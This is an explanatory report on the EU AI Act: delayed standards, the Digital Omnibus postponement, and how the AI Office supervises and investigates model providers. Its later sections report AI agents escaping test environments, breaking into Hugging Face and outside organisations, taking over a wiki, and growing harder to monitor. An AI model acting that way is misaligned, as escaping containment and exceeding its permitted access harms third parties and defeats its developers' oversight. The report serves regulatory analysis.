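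*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

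EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to arrive. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. It covers the quality management system, which Renda and colleagues found so expensive for small companies. The CV-screening start-up can begin there, but it still has no standard to follow for accuracy, data or human oversight.

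Corporate Europe Observatory objected to the committee's membership as well as its pace. By its count, which Euronews (2025) reported in January 2025, 54 of the 143 members represented companies, 24 represented consultancies, and only 9% came from civil society. The public could see neither minutes nor a list of participants. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials answered that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of the bodies' code of conduct, which is a weak response to the complaint about missing minutes.

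The group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission checks the substance of each standard before approving it. But she asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Her request matters more for AI than it would for lifts, because a standard on bias has to set how much unequal treatment of job applicants is tolerable, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

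### From "no stop the clock" to a postponement

The delay gave opponents of the high-risk rules a practical argument as well as an economic one. In a September 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had argued that the number and complexity of EU digital rules held back innovation and burdened smaller companies most. On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that "there is no stop the clock". That September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and on 19 November the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

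The US government had been pressing the Commission too. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the Code, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Some critics therefore saw the Omnibus as a concession to Washington, but its content only partly fits that theory. The US letter was about the rules for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left their timetable unchanged and gave the AI Office more powers. European industry had asked for the delay to the high-risk rules.

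Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after it declared the standards and other support ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament wanted fixed dates and adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45.

A trilogue in late April failed, mainly over AI in products already covered by other safety laws. Parliament wanted to move these products out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the governments resisted. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery out of that regime. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

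| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national test environment ("sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
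| Ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they are the latest dates the Commission proposed. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards early, the rules will not start any sooner.

### What else the Omnibus changed

Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people around the turn of the year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) covers providers of apps built to make such material, as well as providers whose systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. For images of adults, the ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Users break it only if they set out to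 make the material.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts. For example, a program that detects a person in a lift doorway would still be a safety component, but one that chooses which lift to send to which floor would not. Companies slightly above the size limit for small companies now get some of the same relief, such as simpler documentation.

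Machinery is not fully exempt, because the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the separate machinery law. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these provisions should apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers rejected several of the Commission's other proposals. The Commission wanted governments to encourage AI training instead of requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the final law keeps a softer duty for companies to take measures that support staff knowledge. The Commission also proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk tier, but Parliament and the Council kept this requirement. They also cut two months from the time the Commission had proposed giving existing systems to start marking AI-generated content.

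### The case against the Omnibus, and Viola's defence

Critics object first to how the Commission prepared the law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) came with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The Commission argued that the amendments were targeted and technical. That argument is reasonable for the paperwork of notified bodies, but not for a 16-month delay to rules that protect job applicants and borrowers.

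The delay also has a permanent effect. If a high-risk system was on the market before the starting date, the Act covers it only if the provider later significantly changes its design, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A CV-ranking program launched in autumn 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Large companies with many products on sale gain the most.

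Siemens attracts particular suspicion. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, declined to sign the July 2025 letter because he thought a pause did not go far enough, and he called for a fundamental revision of the rules. Siemens makes factory automation equipment, and machinery was the only product group the negotiators moved. The move is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, since machine builders across Germany wanted the same thing and the Commission still has to write equivalent rules. In a separate case about ties to industry, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), four civil society organisations allege a conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI.

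Viola has defended the simplification by arguing that complexity hurts European start-ups most. The cost estimates from 2021 support him. Google can easily afford to set up a quality management system, while the same cost could put a company of ten people out of business. But postponing the rules does not reduce that cost. The law firm White & Case tells its clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". The simpler documentation will save small companies some money, but they would probably save more if CEN and CENELEC finished the standards, because start-ups would no longer have to pay consultants to guess what the law requires.

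## How the AI Office supervises AI companies

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate, but now it can compel them. On its AI Act help desk, the European Commission still calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". These are meetings with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may use its formal powers when the meetings are not sufficient. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

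### From a question to a fine

The AI Office's formal powers build on one another, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand answers and documents, such as technical documentation, training-data summaries and risk reports.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach a model) or by other means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before an evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

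Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, but it can impose a fine without going through every earlier step, because refusing to answer a request is itself punishable.

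A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. It gives companies access to the Commission's file and lets them answer preliminary findings in writing before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The power to recall a model would do little against a model whose parameters anyone can download. The Commission could stop the provider from distributing it, but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

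### Systems, complaints and advisers

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of two groups of AI systems that national authorities would otherwise have overseen, at least in part. The first is systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU regulates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services.

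The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. A start-up that builds CV-screening software on OpenAI's model is supervised by a national authority, but if OpenAI sold its own CV-screening program, the AI Office would supervise it. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, this work mostly concerns the banned practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

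The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the office opened for the start of enforcement. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the office supervises. Companies that build on someone else's model can report the model's provider. People who work with a provider can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may prove the most valuable, because almost everything else the office knows about an unreleased model comes from the company developing it.

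The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. It can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, and the AI Office can respond with an evaluation. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, according to the Commission.

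The AI Board mainly coordinates and advises, and neither it nor the panel can fine anyone. At the board's meeting on 18 November, member states compared their experience of enforcing the bans, and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI presented his plans to get companies to use more AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Too few people

By autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it had more than the 140 planned two years earlier, just before the Omnibus gave it more to supervise.

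The safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, is much smaller. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen counted at least 40 people there in June, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September.

Two important posts stayed empty for a long time. The Commission named a head of safety only in December 2025, 18 months after the office took shape. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, Alessandro Abate, until 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Abate is an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems.

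Pay is one reason for the delays. Transformer found that the AI Office advertised jobs with lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Those are good salaries in academia, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes many of the people who have worked on the largest models. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that there is also an unwritten political wish to balance hiring among the 27 nationalities. Even so, the safety unit has hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

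The British institute has grown much faster. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. It can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. It also started with £100 million, while Transformer puts the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

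The comparison is not entirely fair, because the institute has no law to enforce and its staff can spend their time studying advanced models. The AI Office's staff have to understand the same models and also prepare cases that will survive in court, which is an argument for giving the office more people.

Virkkunen responds to doubts about capacity by saying that the department has help and the AI Office has new powers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, and since August the office has no longer had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to models. The Scientific Panel adds outside expertise. Her answer is reasonable for a single evaluation but less so for several at once, because officials still have to choose the tests, judge the results and defend them against a company's lawyers.

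The German MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

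The Commission asked about security, outside testing and how models are monitored after release. Separately, it pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By then the AI Office had several incidents to examine. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission did not say when it had received the report.

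Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required OpenAI to file the report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It is not obvious that any of these happened. Filing was still fairly safe for OpenAI, because under the Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

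In another incident, in May, OpenAI models escaped a test and reached an outside software service. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Either the reporting threshold is hard to apply or OpenAI applied it selectively. In both cases, the AI Office needs other ways to find out about incidents.

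The most serious cases involved break-ins. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the Commission's demand on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

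In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The next step may be a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

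This is quick by the Commission's usual standards. Under the DSA, which DG CONNECT also enforces, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, and did not fine it until December 2025. A similar timetable for AI would be a problem because OpenAI and Anthropic will have replaced the models involved long before two years are up. A decision would then matter mainly for what it required of the newer models.

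### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The Act also leaves it unclear whether a fine would be lawful. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a model on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority start from this exemption. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The corrective measures also support this reading, since the Commission cannot withdraw or recall a model that is not on sale. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and does not easily fit an agent that escapes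 against its developer's wishes.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. There is some support for this in the text of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know that a model in training will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which would make little sense if the law applied only after release. According to a passage on internal use in the preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

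A company could reply that these duties apply only to models it eventually sells, and that a preamble cannot override an exemption in the law itself. Much therefore depends on whether the models involved were already on sale.

At least one of the two OpenAI models was probably already on the market. Stan calls one of them, Sol, the company's flagship, a word that normally describes a released product. It is unclear whether the other OpenAI model or the Anthropic model had been released. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the Anthropic model only as "recent". If a model was on sale in the EU, its provider can hardly rely on an exemption for testing before release, though it might argue that the tested version was different, for example because it lacked the usual safeguards.

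The Commission may not need to resolve the whole question. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be that the company failed to foresee that a model might escape and failed to contain it, and the break-in would be evidence of that. This is the Commission's most promising argument, particularly because a company can be negligent without wanting its model to attack anyone. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never sells.

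Another difficulty is that both companies disclosed the break-ins before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, although the duties already applied. A court might refuse to let the Commission use the new power to punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's safeguards were still inadequate after that date, which may be why the November questions covered what the companies had changed.

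### Pressure to go further

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from politicians who support the Act. Voss is an ally of von der Leyen and belongs to the same German party. According to Uuk, he said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who pays when AI causes damage.

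Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law is strong enough. He told Soares that the AI Office can already get access to models, run evaluations and restrict dangerous models on the EU market, but that the Commission must give it "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately".

The evidence supports his diagnosis better than it supports a call for new powers. The office has not yet publicly used its power to evaluate a model, and the size of the safety unit limits how often it can do so. But he does not address the testing exemption, which more staff would not remove. If the courts interpret the exemption broadly, lawmakers will have to amend it.

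In November, three research and campaign groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), joined by two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The second request is more useful, because fines based only on a company's own documents can only punish failures that the company has written down.

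Virkkunen does not seem to have answered the letter directly. In Dublin in October, she had said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow them. In November she told the Financial Times that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in were often international and likely to happen again, and that the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. International rules might help with companies outside Europe's reach, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU, so the Commission can act against them without an international agreement.

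Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that a more practical test of enforcement is what regulators do to prevent the next incident, since a company can always say that it has fixed the problem or shut down the model. Regulators could, for instance, require a company to restrict a model's internet access until it has solved its safety problems. This would cost the company far less than a recall and address what went wrong more directly.

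### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

DG CONNECT can also act against OpenAI under the DSA. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the risks the service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

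This route avoids the dispute about testing, because ChatGPT is clearly on the market, but it would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened inside a company's test programme. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, notes that the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train their models. The DSA suits a case about how ChatGPT answers a teenager in distress or a voter looking for a polling station. Böswald recommends that the department's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments, so that each can use what OpenAI tells the other about a model when asking about the chatbot.
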